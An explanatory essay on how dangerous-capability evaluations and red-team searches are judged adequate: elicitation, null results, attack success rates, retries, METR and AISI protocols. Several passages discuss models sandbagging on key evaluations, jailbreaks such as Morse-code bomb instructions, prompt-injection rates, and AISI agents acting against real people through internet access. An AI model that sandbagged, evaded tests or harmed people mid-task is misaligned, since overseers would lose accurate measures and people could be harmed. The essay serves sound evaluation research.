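# How to judge whether AI dangerous-capability evaluations search hard enough

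## Why a failure to find danger depends on the search

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, as do government institutes and specialist firms. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the case for these tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They listed nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, manipulation and weapons acquisition, and wanted the results to guide decisions about training, releasing and securing a model. They distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, which needs its own tests.

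Some developers have since tied such decisions to thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A tester can say that a model falls below this threshold only after looking for these capabilities and not finding them, so the finding depends on how well the tester looked.

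### A cyber test and a biology test

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test how far a model can get when attacking alone. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine that could reach the network but held no login credentials for it. The goal was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division. AISI had not planted a route to it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 successes in 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

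In biology, the usual worry is that a model might help a novice make a weapon they could not make alone. Evaluators call this help "uplift", which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains as the assistance a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. A tester can put expert questions to the model, or compare how far one group of novices gets with the model and another gets with only ordinary sources. Inconclusive results can be hard to act on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies added these safeguards without having shown that the danger existed.

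### Capability and safeguards

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy runs. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from using or sharing a capability it has, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. A capability test tries to get them out of the way, while a safeguard test leaves them on and measures how hard they are to get past. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a safeguard test in which testers attacked four models under identical conditions and expressed the result as a price. Breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 per model, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up.

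GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has a negative result of each sort: it did not complete Zero Energy with its safeguards off, and FAR.AI's testers did not get past its safeguards. Neither result can replace the other. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explains that a score for hazardous knowledge overstates the risk when the model refuses to share what it knows, and a refusal rate understates it when the few answers that slip through are usable. For example, FedScoop reports that on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, the roughly 30 models tested were generally right about half the time and mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that cover the model and its safeguards at every stage from training to release.

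Red teaming is testing in which people or programs actively try to make a system fail or do harm. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning as methods used against safeguards.

### Drawing a capability out

Removing the safeguards does not by itself bring out everything a model can do. A model may fail at a task when a tester simply asks, and manage it with a better prompt or a few more tries. Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists most of the usual means:

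- Prompts can push the model to think strategically or to break the task into steps.
- Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access let the model act and check its own work.
- Repeated sampling produces several candidate answers, and the tester keeps the best one.
- An agent scaffold is software around the model that takes it through a task in rounds, with each result feeding into the next decision.
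- Multi-agent set-ups have several copies of the model criticise or debate one another's work.

Fine-tuning goes further than any of these because it changes the model itself, by training it further on the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) note that simple prompting often fails to bring out a model's full capabilities, and they study when fine-tuning is enough to do so.

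AISI cites research that likens the gains from better ways of drawing out a model's capabilities to multiplying the computing power used in training by between five and twenty. These gains can also be discovered late. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking for step-by-step reasoning could raise its performance significantly. Anyone who tested GPT-3 before then was measuring the model together with a poor way of prompting it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is a claim about a testing configuration. Under-elicitation means that a test shows less capability than a realistic user or attacker could draw out.

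### Counting what the testers found

An attempt is one try at a goal, which is the harmful outcome or task being tested. A campaign is one complete search by one team or program, in which later attempts build on lessons from earlier ones. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and may be a person, a program or another model.

These counts give two ratios. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The break rate is the share of goals that the testers reached at least once, however many attempts that took. The figures below are invented and describe one campaign with three goals.

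| Goal | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Reached at least once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 40% | Yes |
| B | 100 | 2 | 2% | Yes |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0% | No |
| Whole campaign | 300 | 42 | ASR: 14% | Break rate: 2 of 3 (67%) |

A report could truthfully give either 14% or 67%, and readers would form very different views of the model depending on which figure they saw.

All hundred attempts at goal C failed. This is a null result, meaning that the evaluation found no success, or none above its threshold. A hundred failures are compatible with a small true rate of success, but there are other possible explanations. The model may be unable to do C, its safeguards may block C every time, or the team may have spent its hundred attempts on small variations of one poor idea.

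### Why a success tells more than a failure

If the judge is right, a single success shows that the capability can be reached under the conditions of the test, but not necessarily under others. In Zero Energy, for example, a router error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended, and no security staff were watching the network, so the result does not show that the same models could reliably break into a well-defended company.

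A failure is much less conclusive. GPT-5.6 Sol's record in Zero Energy is good evidence that it is worse at this task than the two Astra models in the same set-up, but weaker evidence that it cannot do the task at all. Help Net Security reports that AISI noted that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve results.

The security firm Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra around the model's release. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that the capabilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's later test, the same model compromised a hardened network in every completed run. Irregular may have searched too weakly, but the targets also differed, and AISI's was easier to get into than planned, so the two results cannot settle whether the search or the target made the difference.

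Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, testers have no principled way to know whether better elicitation was possible. Someone may later find a scaffold, a fine-tuning run or a way of interacting with the model that makes it succeed. Testing the components of a capability separately does not establish an upper bound either, because a model that fails on some of them might pick up what it lacks from material it encounters during the full task.

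Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. In the first results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a kind of flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. Since the model stayed the same, the rise must have come from the search. This is strong evidence that a test can miss most of a capability, though a single benchmark cannot show how often that happens. Barnett and Thiergart allow that future models, trained to act as agents, may depend less on scaffolding and so be easier to elicit, but they call that prediction very uncertain.

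*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and argues that the judge's own ability also limits what they can show. A judge can certify only the distinctions it can draw itself, so a model that draws finer ones can pass for the judge's equal, and pressing the model harder will not reveal the difference. On this account, a null result can come from a weak search, a weak judge, or a model that underperforms on purpose (sandbagging).

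### A bounded claim about particular people

A more modest kind of upper bound may hold despite these problems. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that a developer concerned about misuse can identify the people it is worried about and have a red team stand in for them. If the red team is more capable than those people and still cannot get the model to do the dangerous task, those people are unlikely to succeed. The paper's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team is larger than the likely pool of such attackers, and each member is probably more skilled. The bound applies only to those attackers, so more capable users might still get the model to do the task.

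One objection is that outsiders keep inventing new methods, and no red team is more competent than the whole open-source community. Redwood Research replies that a lone attacker would get those methods from published work, which the red team can read too. But the bound holds only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed, so testers have to repeat the exercise as methods improve. The developer also has to keep the model secure on its own servers so that it can respond if a later test finds danger.

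Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse evaluations could work in principle if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Access that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or a version of the model without safety training, would help. But they think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook some routes to harm or under-elicit the model. Attackers who have leaked or openly released model weights have nearly the same advantages as the testers. Evaluators can't make the comparison with a hostile state, because what the state can do is classified. And even if evaluations put a limit on what human attackers could do with a model, the model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out. Redwood Research treats that case separately and considers it harder.

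So the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone meets the conditions, which are comparative. Redwood Research describes the assessment as a comparison of labour and skills, so a tester who wants to make the bounded claim needs a way to state how much searching they did.

### What search effort consists of

Search effort is the skill, time, compute, access and variety of methods that testers put into finding a failure or a capability. AISI similarly describes malicious actors as differing in technical ability, computing resources and knowledge of the field they want to misuse.

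Skill includes knowing how to handle a model and knowing the subject well enough to judge its answers. A model can also have this skill. OpenAI trained a red-teaming model, GPT-Red, which had more success than human red teamers, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026). Time allows testers to learn from one attempt before making the next. Compute allows more attempts and longer ones. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

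Access means what the testers can use, from the model's weights to the open internet, and it can conflict with safe testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to match the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so that search gave the model less access than a real attacker would have.

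Evaluators need to use a variety of methods because a weakness may show up under only one of them. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. More attempts in plain English might never have revealed this. Business Standard reports that Anthropic criticizes single-prompt tests for a related reason, which is that a model that refuses at first may comply later in the conversation.

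Time is the easiest of these components to record, but it is a poor substitute for the rest. AISI set GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the same task, Zero Energy, and both solved it every time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4, because the newer model got more done in each hour. Measuring the search only in hours would therefore give the false impression that AISI searched GPT-6 Astra almost three times as hard. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have been successes.

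## Deciding how much effort the search must match

Whether 24 hours is a long or a short search depends on who else might be searching. A red team could search harder than any novice would and still fall far short of a well-funded criminal group or a state. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers models that a developer believes are incapable of serious cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and the attackers range from non-technical novices to well-resourced states. Under this template, limited elicitation may be enough for a scenario with an unsophisticated attacker, while a sophisticated attacker calls for a more thorough search.

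Ordinary users matter too, because there are so many of them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, point out that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) than users collectively do after release. Tests can also miss failures that only rare inputs trigger. To take invented numbers, a failure that happens once in a million conversations would probably not appear in 10,000 tests but would appear about 100 times in 100 million conversations. Finally, testers may have to consider that the model itself could do something in deployment that nobody got it to do in testing.

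### A science graduate and a funded team

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for two kinds of people who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. A model crosses it if it could replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of such specialists.

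Testers need different skills in the two cases. The graduate depends on the model for most expertise and may not notice when it is wrong, so a test needs participants who would miss the same mistakes. Goemans and colleagues add that participants should be as determined as real attackers, and admit that this is hard to arrange. Evaluators also need to know how well the same people would do with only an internet search. The funded team can correct the model's mistakes and fill in missing steps, so even a partly wrong answer may help it. Testing for that team requires specialists who can do the same.

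The budgets also differ. A graduate can send a model many questions and download a published scaffold, but probably can't pay for much custom training. A team with millions of dollars can fine-tune a model, build its own scaffold and run it thousands of times. An evaluator who spent a week writing prompts may have matched the graduate's effort but has not come close to the team's.

Anthropic considers access both through its products and through theft of the model's weights. For the graduate, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For the team, it recommends protection strong enough that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. If a tester thinks the team could get the weights, the search has to include fine-tuning.

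A state might also have data that no evaluator can get, such as a secret database of software vulnerabilities (Goemans et al.). Fine-tuning works better with better examples, so a state could elicit more capability from the same model than an evaluator using the same method.

To save effort, Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the scenarios that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They think a model that can't help with those is unlikely to pose a high risk in others. Testing in this order is sensible, but failure in the easiest scenarios is a weaker reason to stop testing. A model that makes too many mistakes to help a novice may still save an expert months of work, because the expert can correct them.

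### Limiting what people can do and what the model can do

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation establishes an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. For example, the 100 contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. Generalization-bounding elicitation establishes an upper limit on what the model might do if something in its deployment inputs unlocks dangerous behaviour. In both cases, the developer uses a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it does not trust.

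Clymer and colleagues ask for a red team that is "sufficiently competitive" with likely attackers. They say a developer who claims to have one must first work out who the attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be. In a test of safeguards, the red team has some advantages over real attackers, such as private knowledge of the defences and more freedom to adjust an attack and try again.

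Setting a limit on what the model can do requires other assumptions, because hiring more testers does not help if the model holds back from all of them. Redwood Research considers two methods. The first is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has trained to comply with all requests. The developer has to list the ways in which the model might underperform and argue that this training removes them. That argument is plausible for a general aversion to harm, because the model would probably show the aversion whenever a dangerous task came up in training, and the training would then correct it. But a model that sandbags might do so only on the few evaluations that matter most, and helpful-only training might never correct that behaviour.

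The developer would then need separate evidence that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely. For example, the model might be unable to come up with sandbagging strategies, or its scores might follow the trend from earlier models. The trend is weak evidence when the capability tends to improve unpredictably.

The second method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability, using different tasks for training and testing. This assumes that a model that would sandbag in the test would also sandbag in training, that the training signal penalises sandbagging, and that the training then removes it. Redwood Research imagines a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the training does not correct the sandbagging.

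The training signal can also be poor. Developers often fine-tune on human demonstrations, but a person's way of doing a task may not be the model's best way. On RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with people, the agents checked their score about eight times as often as the people did, so a model trained to imitate people might do worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it rewards the model for results. However, a model could deliberately avoid its best strategies, and then the training would never reward them.

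In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Anthropic is more cautious in the July 2026 version of its policy, saying it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned systems, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### METR's way of treating failures

Testers also need to decide what to do when they read the record of a run and find that the model failed for a silly reason. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, drafted guidelines for this in 2024. The aim was to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. The evaluator uses a development set of tasks to improve the set-up and a separate test set for the final score. The procedure goes roughly like this:

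1. The evaluator does the basic elicitation. This includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. The evaluator also gives it the best available scaffold, with at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way of handling tasks that are too long for the model's working memory.
2. The evaluator runs the development tasks, looks at why the model failed and sorts the failures by how easily more work would fix them.
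3. The evaluator fixes what can be fixed and repeats the process. Work can stop once the easy fixes are done and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure. It can also stop after the five most important causes if new types of failure keep appearing.
4. The evaluator runs the test tasks and treats the remaining failures according to their type.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
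|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to underlying capability | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then let any remaining failures count |
| Trade-off: a fix for this task might cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and let remaining failures count |

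Suppose a model completes 8 of 20 test tasks, for a raw score of 40%, and 5 of its 12 failures come from refusals or bugs. If the evaluator counts those five runs as successes, the score rises to 65%. This may be too high, since a model that refuses a task might have failed it anyway, but an overestimate is the safer mistake if the purpose is to rule out danger.

Sorting the failures is the weak point, because an evaluator who wants a low score can call a failure "real" when a few hours of work would have fixed it. METR therefore wanted evaluators to write down why each run failed, so that a third party could compare the explanations with the transcripts. Its warning signs include a low success rate on easy tasks, which may mean that the elicitation was poor, and a score that drops after reruns, which suggests that someone is gaming the evaluation. At the end, the evaluators declare that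 they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the types of failure behave as it expected. Goemans and colleagues nonetheless adopt a similar stopping rule for the most demanding searches, which continue until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. They also accept adherence to METR's guidelines as indirect evidence of adequate effort. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, still cites METR's example protocol for testing agents in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

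### AISI's protocol and checklist

AISI published an elicitation protocol in July 2025, after two months of standardising how its teams ran these experiments. Methods had been inconsistent and often did not transfer between models or tasks, which made it hard to build on earlier results. The protocol is a checklist with three aims.

The first aim is scientific rigour. Researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide what type of analysis they are doing and run a pilot study. They also check that answers have not leaked into the material used to improve the set-up. The second aim is to share knowledge within the institute, so researchers report both the techniques that worked and those that failed. The third is what AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive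 parts of this work as evolving norms and has a working group to coordinate them.

AISI also uses these experiments to see what different malicious actors could get from a model. A single model could then have several results, one for each kind of attacker.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws on AISI's protocol and suggests how to divide the questions. Evaluators should explore with perhaps two to five questions, then use 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings and keep 20–30% for the final score. With 100 questions, for example, an evaluator might explore with 4, tune on 72 and keep 24 back. The sets must not overlap, or the evaluator may tune prompts to suit the particular questions being scored and get a score that is too high. The network calls overlap one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It treats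 the percentages as a rule of thumb because the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

An outsider with the records could check most of this, including how the evaluator split the questions and which settings they tried. But an evaluator could follow the rule and still use a poor scaffold. The danger in a null result is understating a capability, and reading transcripts helps more with that than splitting the questions, which protects against overstating it. The AI Security Institute notes that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, and that a refusal or trouble with a tool may not reflect a limit on the model's abilities.

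### Leaving a margin for what the search missed

No red team will find every strategy or the best possible scaffold. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is still far from the dangerous capability. Testers can measure this with easier versions of the dangerous task, or with separate parts of it. For example, a series of cyber tasks might get steadily harder and end with an autonomous attack on a real target. If a model can't get past the second task, the margin is the gap in difficulty between that task and the real attack. A model that fails only the last task has almost no margin, even though both models fail the full attack.

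The margin also has to cover improvements that come after the test. Developers can forecast these improvements and leave room for them, or keep the weights secure and test again when better tools appear. Developers who release the weights openly can't withdraw the model, so they have to get the forecast right. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that the model would not become dangerous even if it improved somewhat after release.

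It is hard to say how large a margin is, as Anthropic found when it tried to put a number on one. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentioned a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In an October 2024 review of its compliance with that policy, the company admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but it was assessing its own tests. Under a later version of the policy, the company could keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model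 met that standard.

Margins also shrink as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Clymer and colleagues had already rated arguments from inability as potentially strong for weak models but poorly suited to very capable ones, which would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

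### What the EU and the companies require

According to the International Network, the appendix on model evaluations in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test, not a fault in the test. External validity means the result holds under real-world conditions, so a search much weaker than that of real attackers should fail this requirement. Reproducibility is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, provided they have the prompts, the settings and access to the same model. To check external validity, they would also need to know something about the attackers.

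Anthropic's July 2026 policy specifies the people the company is worried about, but Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and it acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. Anthropic publishes the thresholds and its Risk Reports. It redacts sensitive details from the reports, although outside reviewers may see more.

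One of Anthropic's plans includes a measurable standard for search effort. The company wants its internal red team to become better at finding possible jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders who report flaws. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic had succeeded if it published what each group found and how much time and access each had. But the standard applies to safeguards, not capabilities, and bug bounty participants may be less determined or less well funded than a serious attacker.

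*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, quotes the company as treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The commentary objects that these evaluations are meant to find an upper bound. OpenAI is right about what a single test can show, but its wording leaves open how far the company thinks the true capability might exceed the measured result. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to showing externally that its safeguards are sufficient. That would let outsiders judge the safeguards, but they would still need details of the elicitation to judge a finding that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach, alongside a newer document on how its practices fit the EU code and Californian law.

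OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity also differs from Anthropic's weapons thresholds because it does not mention any particular attacker. It concerns what the model can do largely on its own, so a red team must give the model good tools and a large budget but does not need to imitate a criminal group's skills. OpenAI can also respond before the search is complete. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards.

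Goemans and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed interest in moving towards safety cases. The researchers' template would require a developer to name the attacker, justify the level of elicitation and give the transcripts to independent reviewers. The reviewers could then see what the red team had tried, but would still have to judge whether a real attacker would have tried more.

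## Checking what an attack success rate counts

Reports often sum up a red team's work in one percentage, the attack success rate. Reviewers need to know what that percentage counts before they can ask whether a real attacker would have tried more.

### Attempts and retries

If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance per attempt, this comes to about 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392. The increase comes entirely from making more attempts, not from a better attack.

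The formula assumes that all goals are equally hard. An average success rate of 1% per attempt can also come from a few easy goals and many impossible ones, and then retries help much less. The table compares three invented sets of goals, each with a 1% average.

| Goals | Reached in 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per attempt | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
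| Half have a 2% chance, half are impossible | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| One in twenty has a 20% chance, the rest are impossible | 1% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Real results tend to fall between these cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent and the goals equally hard, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The actual rates were probably lower because some goals were much harder than others or because later attempts were too similar to earlier ones. Either way, nobody could have calculated the 63% from the 4.7% alone.

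Comparing a single-attempt success rate with a rate over several attempts can be badly misleading. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For Meta's Muse Spark, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. That is about eight times Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts, but about 80 times its single-attempt rate, so comparing the mismatched figures would make Muse Spark look far easier to attack relative to Opus 5.

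Some developers publish both rates. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten tries at each. Anthropic reported the share of all tries that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did. If 129 of the 1,290 tries had succeeded, the first rate would have been 10%, but the second could have been anything from 10%, if the successes fell in only 13 environments, to 100%, if there was one in each. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advises evaluators to test attacks over multiple attempts because the results may be more realistic.

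The attack success rate also depends on when a team stops trying each goal. Suppose there are two goals with a budget of 100 attempts each, where one goal has a 50% chance per attempt and the other is impossible. A team that uses the whole budget will have about 50 successes in 200 attempts, or 25%. A team that moves on after its first success will typically need two attempts for the easy goal and use all 100 on the other, for a rate of about 1%, even though both teams reached half the goals.

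*The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a rule that lowers the rate instead, by counting an attack prompt only if it passes a repeated evaluation. The rate can drop sharply as the required number of passes rises from one to ten, because prompts that had worked by luck no longer qualify. For example, a prompt that works nine times in ten would succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

The most useful rate depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry freely and recognise a good answer needs only one success, so the share of goals reached within a realistic number of attempts is the better guide. If a failed attempt is likely to get the attacker's account closed, the rate for the first attempt matters more.

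### Choosing the goals

A rate can also be high because the goals were easy or harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. The models in that study complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack. Some requests were innocuous, such as one asking how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

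Nobody had calibrated the difficulty of the requests across categories either, so a higher rate for one type of harm than another may only mean its requests were easier. The same caution applies to a dangerous-capability evaluation that reports 30% on chemistry and 5% on cyberattacks.

Testers may also develop an attack on the same requests they use to score it, which can inflate its success rate. If they try several attacks, they can combine the results in different ways. Suppose three attacks reach four, four and three of ten goals, and together they reach nine. The best single attack scores 40%, while the three together score 90%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers had used the name "Top-1" for both calculations.

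### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of something more general than the attempts in one test. To say what it estimates, testers need to specify three things:

- The success criterion, s, determines which responses count as harmful.
- The goal distribution, D, is the population of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent.
- The conditions, C, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

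"Attack success rate" can mean either the probability that the system's response to a request drawn from D meets s in a single attempt, or the probability that at least one response in K attempts does, so two reports may use the term for different quantities.

Comparing two attack success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim someone wants to make. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its probability. For a rate to be accurate, the test requests have to represent the target distribution of requests, D, and the judge has to apply the success criterion, s, correctly.

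Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with a medical trial. If doctors compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would be unsound however many patients took part. A larger sample would reduce random error, but the two quantities would still be different.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The researchers judged GCG on one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to select the best. As the earlier arithmetic shows, 392 tries can turn a 1% chance of success per try into a 98% chance of at least one success. Generation Exploitation may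 still be the better attack, but these figures don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the candidate prompts it produces as it runs.

They then tested how much the settings mattered on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% under most settings, including ones that made the output more random, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the randomness. More random output made success less likely on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from almost zero to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

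Test conditions can change a result just as much. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Reporting either result as the overall success rate for Opus 4.6 would be misleading.

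*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024), concluded that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper allows more comparisons and doesn't require identical procedures, since a test of toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French. Even repeating an identical test can mislead if a developer has trained the newer model on the test questions.

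### Asking the unchanged request equally often

A simple way to check whether an elaborate attack helps is to give the plain request the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat each request 50 times in its original wording, at a setting that made its output very random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the methods may have done no better than repeating the plain request.

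In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 50 harmful requests and a more ordinary level of randomness. Llama 2 7B gave no successful answers when they asked each request once. When they asked each one 100 times, a judge based on the Qwen3 model found at least one success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers checked the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%. Asking only once had therefore missed a good deal of unsafe behaviour that could be found simply by repeating the requests.

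Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting this matched baseline alongside the usual single-attempt one. If an attack succeeds on 60% of goals within 100 tries and the plain request succeeds on 50% within the same number, the attack adds only ten percentage points. Comparing it with a single plain request would credit the attack with gains that came from repetition.

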